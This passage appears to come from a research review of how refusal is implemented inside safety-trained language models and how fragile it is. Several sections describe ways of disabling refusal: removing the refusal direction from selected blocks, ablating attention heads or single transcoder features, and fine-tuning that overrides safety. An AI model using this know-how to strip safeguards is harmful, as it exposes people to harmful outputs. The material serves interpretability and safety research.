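In the models trained with reasoning, attribution patching often gave a component's effect the opposite sign from exact patching. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that attribution captures a component's direct effect but misses its indirect effects through later layers. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because the gradient includes indirect effects too. However, it doesn't account for how the slope changes between the original and patched activations.

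The paper's formulas also follow different conventions. The paper divides the exact effect by the gap between the harmless and harmful logit differences, which is normally negative, but its printed attribution formula has no such division. A component that supports refusal would then have a positive exact effect and a negative attribution score. However, this mismatch alone would reverse signs in every model, whereas the paper singles out the models trained with reasoning.

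The size of the gap between the harmful and harmless runs may be more relevant. These models often write their reasoning before they answer, so the two runs may differ little at the measured token. Dividing by a small gap inflates every effect. If the gap has the wrong sign on some prompts, dividing by it reverses the effects on those prompts.

Attribution should be fairly accurate in the last MLP block, because only the final normalisation and the output matrix (plus a cap on the logits in Gemma) separate it from the logits. A reversed sign in that block would therefore suggest a problem with the measurement, while reversed signs only in earlier blocks would suggest curvature.

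#### Why Gemma's rankings were unstable

After imitation training or preference optimisation, Gemma's components had such similar effects that a little noise could reorder them. A rough calculation shows how much noise this takes. If effects and errors are both roughly normal, the expected correlation is:

correlation ≈ spread of effects / √(spread² + noise²)

A correlation of 0.45 means that the noise is about twice the spread of the effects, while at 0.93 it is only 0.4 times the spread. If the noise were the same in all the models, the spread in the Gemma model trained with reasoning would need to be five times as wide to explain the difference in correlation. Its effects range from −0.44 to +0.25, about three times the range in the other two models, so near-equal effects probably explain much of the instability but perhaps not all of it.

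The top of the ranking was also less stable in these two Gemma models. The component with the largest effect stayed among the top five in about 80% of samples, compared with at least 95% in the other seven models. For components below first place, the figure was under 50%.

The near-equal effects are also too large for simple redundancy. Ten components with effects of at least 0.24 add up to at least 2.4 times the whole difference between harmful and harmless prompts, which fits an AND-like arrangement better.

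A measurement artefact could also explain the numbers. In separate steering experiments, the researchers found that attaching their intervention code with its strength set to zero could change a model's performance. If something similar happened during patching, it could have added about the same amount to every component's effect. Patching each component with its own activation would test this, because the effect should then be exactly zero.

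The bootstrap also misses variation between runs, because it resamples prompts from a single run. In two runs of the same Gemma model, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts switched between refusal and compliance. The rankings may therefore be less stable than the correlations suggest.

#### What five layers leave out

Patching the residual stream at a layer replaces everything the model has computed up to that point. If each of 32 layers adds an equal share of the refusal signal at the last token, a patch after layer 16 transfers half of the effect and a patch after layer 32 transfers all of it, although the last layer contributed only about 3%. Ranking layers by this effect therefore favours late ones, even when earlier layers contribute just as much.

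The selected layers match what this bias would produce. They were the last five of 42 in the Gemma model trained by imitation and the last five of 36 in the Qwen model trained with reasoning. Attribution patching therefore covered mainly components that turn an existing signal into words, and could not find a head in the middle of the network that first writes the refusal direction.

Steering results give some reason to look at the layers where the refusal direction's normalised size is large. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, adding the direction in layers 22 to 26, where its size was large, strengthened refusal and lowered the share of successful attacks from 36.0% to 17.2%. Adding it in the five layers chosen by patching lowered the share only from 38.0% to 32.8%.

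A vector added at an earlier layer can affect more later layers, so this doesn't prove that refusal begins in layers 22 to 26. The results also come from single runs. In Qwen, a similar intervention in the imitation-trained model lowered attack success from 32.8% to 5.6%, but accuracy on general questions also fell from 59% to 30%, so general damage to the model may explain part of the drop in attack success. Still, a layer's rank under residual-stream patching is evidently a poor predictor of where an intervention will have the most influence.

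Choosing layers by their own contributions would reduce the bias. An experimenter could patch only what each layer adds to the residual stream, or measure how much the effect increases from one layer to the next.

### Where the trained weights are

Weight comparisons point to earlier parts of the network. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) developed the method on instruction following rather than refusal. In its tasks, the model has to write replies that meet a checkable condition, such as using only capital letters or no commas. The main experiments compare base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters.

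A condition like this applies to a whole reply, so a first-token measure would miss much of it. The researchers instead computed the average difference between activations with and without the instruction, at one layer of the tuned model. They then measured how closely the base model's activation pointed in this direction:

effect = (similarity after the swap − similarity in the base model) / (similarity in the tuned model − similarity in the base model)

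If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model and 0.7 in the tuned model, a neuron whose weights raise the similarity from 0.2 to 0.25 has an effect of 0.1, because 0.05 is a tenth of the 0.5 difference between the models. A study of refusal could use the refusal direction in the same way.

#### Sources and relays

On the capital-letters task, copying activations between the models highlighted attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights highlighted neurons in early layers. The two sets of components overlapped little. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons start the signal and the middle heads collect it and pass it on.

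Further tests support this. Disabling a few middle heads badly damaged the tuned model's performance, but copying them into the base model restored little of it. The early neurons did better on both tests. The researchers also traced which neurons supply the 20 strongest middle heads. On average, about 35% of the neurons traced from a head were also on the list from weight patching, compared with about 55% for the best-matching head.

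Disabling a fairly small group of the early neurons could make performance collapse, although no single neuron accounted for much of the behaviour. Swapping weights one neuron at a time may therefore understate how much such a group matters, as in the example where *w* and *v* had to change together.

#### How well the gradient estimate worked

Sun and colleagues compared exact weight swaps with the gradient estimate, averaging over six tasks:

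| Model | Overlap in top 20 heads | Overlap in top 1,000 neurons | Exact time, neurons | Gradient time, neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama 2 13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

An overlap of 66% means that the estimate identified about 13 of the 20 most important heads. This is useful for a first screen that keeps extra candidates, but too low for a final ranking. For neurons, the overlap fell as the models grew. With only three models, size may not be the reason, but the drop matters because an exact search over neurons becomes impractical in large models.

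#### Refusal in the weight differences

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) studied refusal by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its method learns a ranking of the weight differences by testing many mixtures of the two models' weights, rather than taking a single gradient, so it can account for changes that matter only in combination.

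In the 8B model, about 1% of the weights held enough of the difference between the base and safety-trained models to account for most refusals. The second quarter of the layers (roughly layers 9 to 16 of 32) contained a disproportionate share of these selected weights, as did the attention weights that produce values. Almost none of the selected weights represent individual tokens. In the 1B model, the selected weights were spread fairly evenly across the layers, with slightly fewer in the early ones.

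These locations fit a signal that starts well before the layers where it most affects the reply. Nguyen and colleagues found their largest effects for Llama-3.1-8B in the last few layers. Both results can be right if training changed weights in the middle layers and late MLP blocks act on the output of those layers. But the two Llama models did not have the same safety training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

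The value weights are interesting because Cheng and colleagues found that steering also acts mainly through values. Sun and colleagues would have missed these weights with their version of weight patching, because they swapped only each head's query and output weights. They left out the key and value weights because several heads can share one set of keys and values in these models.

Other small sets of weights might work nearly as well, and the learning procedure was not required to find them all. The result still shows that much of the refusal-related difference between the models can be separated from their other differences. A gradient-based ranking of the same differences was less selective. Changing its top 1% lowered accuracy on an instruction-following test from 75% to 48%, while changing the top 1% of the learned ranking lowered it to 72%.

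### What later fine-tuning leaves in place

If refusal depends on a small adjustment to an existing network, later training might undo the adjustment and leave the rest of the mechanism intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined this by comparing safety-trained models before and after a short round of fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data. The fine-tuning greatly weakened refusal but affected other abilities less.

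They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as though the model ended there. At each layer of a Llama model, they recorded:

margin = highest logit among refusing tokens − highest logit among complying tokens

Before the fine-tuning, the refusing tokens had a higher logit than the complying tokens in the late layers. After it, the refusing tokens' logit still rose through the middle and late layers, but the complying tokens' logit rose earlier and by more, so it was never overtaken. Guo and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning overrode the refusal signal without erasing it.

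This is decent evidence, though logits for many tokens may grow with depth. Comparison with a set of unrelated tokens would show how much of the rise is specific to refusal.

#### Is the last layer responsible?

To test for a cause, the researchers copied the residual stream at the first position of the reply from the original model into the fine-tuned one:

effect = (patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (original margin − fine-tuned margin)

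The effect grew with depth, and copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the margin. The researchers take this to mean that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change.

The figure can't support that conclusion. The model calculates its logits directly from the state after the final layer, so replacing that state replaces nearly the whole answer, whichever layers produced it. The missing 3.1% mostly reflects small changes to the final normalisation and output matrix. As with Nguyen and colleagues' choice of layers, the useful measure is how much the effect rises at each layer. A sharp jump at the last layer would support the conclusion, while a steady climb would suggest changes throughout the network. Patching only the output of the final MLP block would be a cleaner test.

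Guo and colleagues used squared gradients to estimate how sensitive a refusal is to each part of the weights. Safety training lowered this sensitivity by a factor of about 100 across most layers. After the later fine-tuning, the sensitivity rose 11-fold in the output weights of the last MLP block, compared with 1.2-fold for a science task.

Saturation may again explain the overall drop. When a refusing token's probability rises from 90% to 99%, the factor 1 − p in its gradient falls tenfold and the square of that factor 100-fold, even if nothing else in the network changes. If the model later became less confident, the sensitivity would go back up. But a common factor would affect all layers alike, and sensitivity kept falling in the middle layers while it rose in the last ones. That difference is harder to attribute to saturation and suggests that the late MLP blocks changed in some way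 that matters to refusal.

#### How easily refusal returns

Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0% after the short fine-tuning. Starting each reply with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry" also helped, without any training. In one model, it reduced the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%.

The phrase is weaker evidence than it looks, because text that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal, and even a model without safety training might continue it that way. Recovery from ten examples is more persuasive, but it would be stronger evidence if the researchers had given the base model the same ten examples. If the base model also immediately learned to refuse, the quick recovery would be evidence about pretraining and would show little about what safety training left behind.

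### New machinery or a new use for the old?

Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%, while both refused about 3% of harmless requests. The exact rates depend on the prompt format, but these models evidently had some tendency to refuse harmful requests before safety training.

They then tested whether the base and chat models use the same direction. Adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base models of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B raised their refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, but also made them refuse harmless ones. Removing the direction almost eliminated the base models' own refusals. So even before safety training, the base models were using this direction, and their later layers could turn it into a refusal.

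#### Did the base models learn it from chat models?

Both base models came out after ChatGPT, so their training text may include its refusals. Readers of the post also pointed out that recent base models often learn from more than raw web text. The report for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes pretraining on synthetic text and instruction data, and Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its training data. Such base models have already had some of the training that the comparison is meant to isolate.

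LLaMA 1 7B is a better test because nearly all its training data predate ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, and adding a refusal direction induced refusals. But removing the direction did not stop its own refusals. Vicuna stopped refusing when Vicuna's direction was removed, but not when LLaMA 1's was.

Chat training therefore seems to have changed more in this model, perhaps by adding a mechanism that the base model lacked. Kissane and colleagues are cautious about the reason, since LLaMA 1 is also less capable and its refusals were often claims not to understand, which may need a different direction.

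#### What changes and what stays

Du and colleagues contrast refusal with factual knowledge. They patched the residual stream at every layer and token position to find where models represent facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting maps for the base and instruction-tuned models correlated at 0.98 or higher on seven datasets. They set all values in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, which hides small differences, but the main locations clearly agreed. The direction that separates true from false statements also stayed much the same.

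The refusal direction differed between the base and trained models, and only the trained version transferred well. This agrees with the Vicuna result and doesn't contradict the findings for Qwen and Gemma, where the successful transfer was from the chat model to the base model.

The asymmetry may arise because safety training creates a direction that the base model happens to respond to but rarely produces, or because the base model's direction is a poor estimate. When a model refuses only half of all harmful requests, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts will partly reflect their topics. Computing the direction from harmful requests that the base model refused and similar ones that it answered would help distinguish these explanations.

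Evidence from recent models suggests that safety training reuses mechanisms already in the base model. Base models can recognise many harmful requests and already have layers that turn a refusal direction into a refusal, so safety training mainly has to make harmful requests produce that direction more reliably. Changing a small share of the weights, concentrated in the middle of the network, could plausibly do this, but it would also leave refusal easy to override later.

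But Nguyen and colleagues found different components after the three training methods, so reuse can't mean that training simply strengthens one fixed circuit. Different training methods seem to reuse different existing parts, and the LLaMA 1 results suggest that training sometimes creates new ones. Researchers could measure how much of refusal is new by swapping weights between a chat model and a base model with fully documented training data, then measuring the exact effects of the highest-scoring groups.

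## Interventions on groups of components: how widely refusal is spread

If several components can each keep a model refusing, changing one at a time will miss them. A more direct test is to change many together. This divides the model into a group and everything outside it, and raises three questions:

- Is the group necessary, so that refusals stop when an experimenter disables it?
- Is the group sufficient, so that the model still refuses when only the group works normally?
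- Can the components outside the group do the job without it?

Disabling a group of components shows whether it is necessary for refusal. If refusals continue, the rest of the model can produce them without it. Testing whether the group is sufficient needs a separate experiment. In Llama-2-7b-chat, for example, disabling six heads did not stop refusals, but inserting the same heads' activity from a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one pushed the model towards refusing.

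Adding the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, can't answer these questions, because it causes refusals whichever components normally supply the signal.

### Controls for a group experiment

Disabling a large group of components can damage a model generally, and a damaged model may stop refusing for reasons that have little to do with safety. The basic control is to disable random groups of the same size, which should also resemble the chosen group in other ways, such as coming from the same layers. Random autoencoder features should also be active on the prompt, since otherwise almost any chosen group will look important by comparison.

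The replies also have to be coherent, because classifiers such as Llama Guard can flag gibberish as harmful. In experiments that strengthen refusal, a classifier may make the opposite error and count a garbled reply as safe.

Finally, the model should behave as before on harmless prompts. It should still answer ordinary questions after an intervention that strengthens refusal, and its answers should be about as good after one that weakens refusal.

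### Removing the refusal direction from selected blocks

The most systematic group test comes from Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*. They studied four chat models with about 2 to 24 billion parameters, treating each MLP block as one component and all the attention heads in a layer as another. In each model, they computed a refusal direction at one layer and removed it from the outputs of the components before that layer. They then dropped components from the intervention one by one, starting with those that mattered least, and stopped when dropping another would have brought back too many refusals.

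The table gives the effect on refusal as a share of the effect of removing the direction from the residual stream at the chosen layer.

| Model | Components in the group | Effect, group only | Effect, excluded components only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 of 29 | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 | 90.9% | 34.6% |

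The groups contain 28% to 48% of the components before the chosen layer. Siu and colleagues call them sufficient, meaning that intervening on the group is enough to weaken refusal. Without the group's output along the direction, most of the model's own refusals stop, and the excluded components can't replace that output, so the group is necessary for those refusals. In Gemma and Phi, intervening on the excluded components changes almost nothing, so the group is also sufficient to keep the model refusing. In Qwen, the excluded components matter on a fair number of prompts.

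Mistral's figure of 100.5% depends on the baseline. Removing the direction from every component before the chosen layer has a larger effect than removing it once from the residual stream, and Mistral's group achieves about 92% of that larger effect.

#### How concentrated are the groups?

The groups are less selective than the percentages suggest. Mistral's group includes every MLP block in layers 9 to 16, the last eight before the chosen layer. Phi's and Gemma's groups contain similar unbroken runs. The search mainly excluded early layers and many attention blocks.

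The groups also account for only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction, so the excluded components must write the rest. A threshold would explain why removing them has so little effect. Suppose ten late components each add 1 unit of refusal signal, the early ones add nothing, and the model refuses if the total is at least 5. Removing the signal from six of the late components leaves 4, and the model complies. Removing it from the other four and all the early ones leaves 6, and the model still refuses. The search would return a group of six, although any six of the ten would have worked.

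Repeated searches give some evidence against such interchangeable parts. Siu and colleagues ran the search four times for each model, breaking ties at random. Between 8 and 12 components appeared in all four runs, and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some. But all the runs started from the same shortlist. Testing random groups of components from the same layers would be a stronger test, but the researchers don't report one.

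They found that no single component could sustain refusal. Before the final round of pruning, letting any one component keep its output along the direction brought back almost no refusals. Sparing one component made a clear difference only in the smaller final groups.

#### Attention and MLP blocks

Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. MLP blocks tended to write towards refusal on both kinds of prompt. In Qwen, the MLP blocks in layers 12 and 14 contributed negatively to the difference but were still part of the group.

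Removing a block's output and patching it can lead to different conclusions about whether the block supports refusal, even when both measurements are exact. If a block writes 3 units of the refusal direction on harmful prompts and 4 on harmless ones, its contribution to the difference is −1. Removing its output on a harmful prompt takes away 3 units, but replacing it with the output from the harmless run adds 1.

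#### Half of the dimensions

Siu and colleagues also report that refusal is sparse within each component's output, because about half of the coordinates carry nearly all of the effect. They kept the largest coordinates of the refusal direction until these made up 95% of its squared length, which took 51% to 54% of them. A direction with coordinates drawn at random from a normal distribution would need about 55%, so by this measure the refusal direction is hardly sparser than a random one.

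#### Side effects

Removing the direction from every component before the chosen layer lowered Phi-4-mini's score by 22 points on a general-knowledge test and 28 points on school mathematics. Removing it from only the selected group lowered those scores by about 2 points and 1 point. The selected version also left nearly half of the coordinates unchanged, which may explain part of this advantage. In the other three models, neither version lowered scores by more than 3 points. Llama Guard judged only whether replies were harmful, but the researchers saw little change in fluency in their sample replies.

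### Attention heads that support refusal

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, make a stronger claim that refusal is concentrated in a few heads. They ranked the heads of four chat models by the size of their output along the refusal direction, then disabled the highest-ranked heads on 50 harmful prompts. Disabling about 50 heads, which is about 5% of the 1,024 heads in each of three of the models, substantially weakened refusal.

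In an even stronger result, *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2025) reports that disabling one head made Llama-2-7b-chat respond to 16 times as many harmful requests. This ratio is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If the model originally responded to 1% of the requests, it would now respond to 16% and still refuse 84%. When Arditi and Obeso disabled six heads in the same model, it kept refusing strongly.

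The two studies of safety heads also differ on where the important heads are. Huang and colleagues found them in the middle and upper layers, while the earlier study found them mainly in early layers. The ranking methods may explain this difference, because ranking heads by direct output misses early heads that act through later components.

Disabling around 200 heads made replies very short or incoherent. In an older Qwen model, the share of replies beginning "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by" rose from zero with 50 heads disabled to 4% with 100, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. A search for apologies would count these confused replies as refusals, so the model seemed to become safer again as the number of disabled heads grew.

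#### Training that spreads refusal

Huang and colleagues then tried to make refusal depend on more heads. They trained each model further on its own replies to 256 harmful instructions, switching off each head with a probability of one half. They left all heads on for ordinary instructions. Because any head could be off when the instruction was harmful, the training encouraged the model to learn several ways to refuse.

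After this training, disabling the top-ranked heads weakened refusal much more gradually than before. The original models gave harmful replies to between 38% and 100% of disguised requests, depending on the model and type of disguise. The retrained models did so for at most 21%, and three of the four for at most 2%. Scores on ordinary tests changed by at most about 3 points, and the models refused about as many harmless but suspicious-looking requests as before.

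These are good results, but the comparison is with the original models. The extra safety training might have helped even with every head switched on, so the right baseline would be the same training without randomly switching heads off. If the training works as intended, it also makes refusal harder to map, because each head becomes easier to replace and tests of single heads become less informative.

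### Attention heads that work against refusal

Some components push a model towards compliance. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, looked for them in reasoning models. They trained a classifier to predict refusal from a model's internal activity and tracked its predictions through the written reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose and stayed high, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning.

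To find the cause, the researchers passed each head's output through the classifier separately. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the refusal score. Disabling 3% brought the rate of harmful replies below 10%. Two of the models had originally given harmful replies to 31% and 32% of direct requests. The paper describes the 3% both as a share of these heads and as the cutoff for choosing them.

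This suggests that the models could already refuse and that some heads were preventing them. But a model without these heads might also refuse harmless requests, and the researchers report no such test for this intervention. Llama Guard may also have counted some damaged replies as safe, although the researchers kept the number of disabled heads small because disabling many could make the text collapse. Yin and colleagues warn that self-repair and the heads' other functions limit what disabling them can show.

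A map that keeps only components with positive refusal scores would leave these heads out. A ranking by the absolute size of the scores would include them, but could mix them with components that support refusal. Huang and colleagues ranked heads this way, so their top 50 may have included both kinds.

### Features that become active after others are removed

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* searched the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B for autoencoder features that refusal depends on. For each harmful prompt, the researchers removed features similar to the refusal direction and then narrowed the set. Across 861 prompts, they found 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in Llama.

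These totals don't show that refusal is more concentrated in Llama. The search covered up to 200 features per layer in Gemma but apparently only ten in Llama, where larger sets made the replies incoherent. Ten features in each of the 11 layers searched would give exactly 110, so Llama's total may just be the limit of the search.

Of the features the search selected, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma were inactive on prompts for which it had selected them. Removing only the active features made refusal fail on 372 prompts instead of about 600 in Llama, and on 103 instead of about 280 in Gemma. Removing a feature that stays inactive should do nothing, so some of the inactive features had evidently switched on once the others were removed.

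Attribution patching would miss these features, as it misses any backup that is inactive in both runs.

It's less clear that these features form a spare safety mechanism. In Llama, about 72% of them switched on at the marker that begins the text. These models process text from left to right, so activity at the first position can't depend on the request. The features that switched on there were responding to the removal of other features. They could still affect the reply, because later positions attend to the first one. In Gemma, the newly active features appeared at a wider range of tokens, so more of them could have been responding to the request.

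The researchers also strengthened these features on harmless prompts. Gemma then generated claims that meditation is illegal or refusals to explain how to make pasta, although stronger settings produced broken sentences. Llama mostly generated broken text containing the word "no". These results are some evidence that the features can cause refusal in Gemma, but very little evidence that they can in Llama.

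In a control, removing equal numbers of randomly chosen active features ended no refusals in Llama and only five in Gemma. However, removing the selected features also raised Llama's average loss on ordinary text from 2.46 to 3.35, about a 2.4-fold increase in perplexity. Removing the refusal direction left the loss unchanged. Some of the effect on Llama's refusals may therefore come from general damage that removing random features doesn't cause.

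A later step used a statistical model of feature interactions to find additional features. Removing these alone ended refusal in 330 of 372 cases in Llama, but in only 8 cases in Gemma. In Llama, removing them also switched off some of the original features and greatly weakened the rest. The two sets therefore seem to work partly in sequence, so that removing either one stops refusal, rather than simply as alternatives.

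### Removing one feature and restoring one feature

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* reports much larger effects from single features. In it, Swain and Dutta used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but break down what an MLP block computes from its input. In each of five models, they selected 50 features that were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones. They removed each feature in turn while the model wrote its reply.

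In each model, between 78% and 100% of the features changed at least one refusal into a harmful reply when removed individually. Removing the strongest feature did so on 82.5% of the tested prompts in the chat model Gemma 3 4B and 53.8% in Qwen3-8B. These are the highest figures among 50 features, each tested only on prompts where it was active. The researchers report no comparison with removing single random features.

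A related experiment included a random control. The researchers amplified the active features that suppress a safety feature, rather than removing the safety feature itself. At the strongest setting, the safety feature's activity fell by 42% on average and 29% of refusals became harmful replies. Amplifying random features from the same layers changed only 5% of refusals.

The reverse experiment used requests that Gemma 2 2B had refused, together with reworded versions that it answered. On each reworded request, the researchers restored one feature to its activity level on the original request. This brought refusal back in 27 of 182 cases (14.8%). They conclude that refusal depends on several features together, so restoring one is not enough to bring it back, even though losing one can stop it.

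That conclusion is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Of the ten features tested, only three were less active on average on the reworded prompts. Setting each of those three back to its original level restored refusal in 10%, 20% and 25% of cases. Another five had become more active, so "restoring" them meant turning them down, and one of these had the highest success rate, 30%. The other two had the same average activity on both versions of the prompt, so there was little to restore.

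Another problem is that this Gemma 2 2B is the base version, which has no safety training and "refuses" by changing the subject or repeating the request. The paper includes examples chosen for a large change in behaviour. In one, the model responds to a request for classified documents with a news item about a congressional vote. With a feature removed, it writes about a congressional subpoena instead, and neither reply discloses anything. The removal results for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-8B deserve more weight because these are chat models.

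### Concentrated or distributed?

The studies disagree partly because they count different units. The group in Gemma 2 2B makes up 48% of the components before the chosen layer, but only about 25% of those in the whole model. Siu and colleagues would have found a different share if they had counted heads, neurons or features. The 5% of heads in Huang and colleagues' study and the 8% to 11% of edges that carry a steering vector's effect aren't comparable with either figure.

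The interventions also differ. Siu and colleagues removed only one direction from each output, while Huang and colleagues removed everything a head wrote. In the second kind of experiment, a head can therefore look important because it does something else that the reply needs.

Many components can take part in refusal even if disabling a small group of them is enough to stop it. If a signal has to pass through 20 components in a row, disabling any one of them stops it. Such a chain would make refusal easy to break and hard to rebuild from one component, and would also fit the uniformly large effects that Nguyen and colleagues found in two Gemma models. Claims that refusal is concentrated and claims that it is distributed can both be true of the same model, because the first often rest on how few components an experimenter has to disable and the second on how little a single component can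 do by itself.

Models probably also differ in how widely refusal is spread. Siu and colleagues used the same method on every model they compared, and the excluded components had almost no effect in Gemma and Phi but a clear effect in Mistral and Qwen. Four models are too few to tell whether the difference comes from size, architecture or training.

Findings on the importance of single components are harder to reconcile. Patching one head rarely changes a reply, and Tan found little effect from patching whole blocks one at a time in an earlier Gemma model. Yet Swain and Dutta could end most of the tested refusals by removing one feature of one MLP block. Duration may explain some of the difference, because Swain and Dutta kept the feature switched off for the whole reply, which could run to hundreds of tokens, while a patch at the end of the prompt acts only once. The measure also matters,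 since Tan scored the start of a reply and Swain and Dutta judged the whole text. None of these studies removed both a single feature and its entire MLP block from the same chat model, so it is unclear whether the feature results would hold in a direct comparison.
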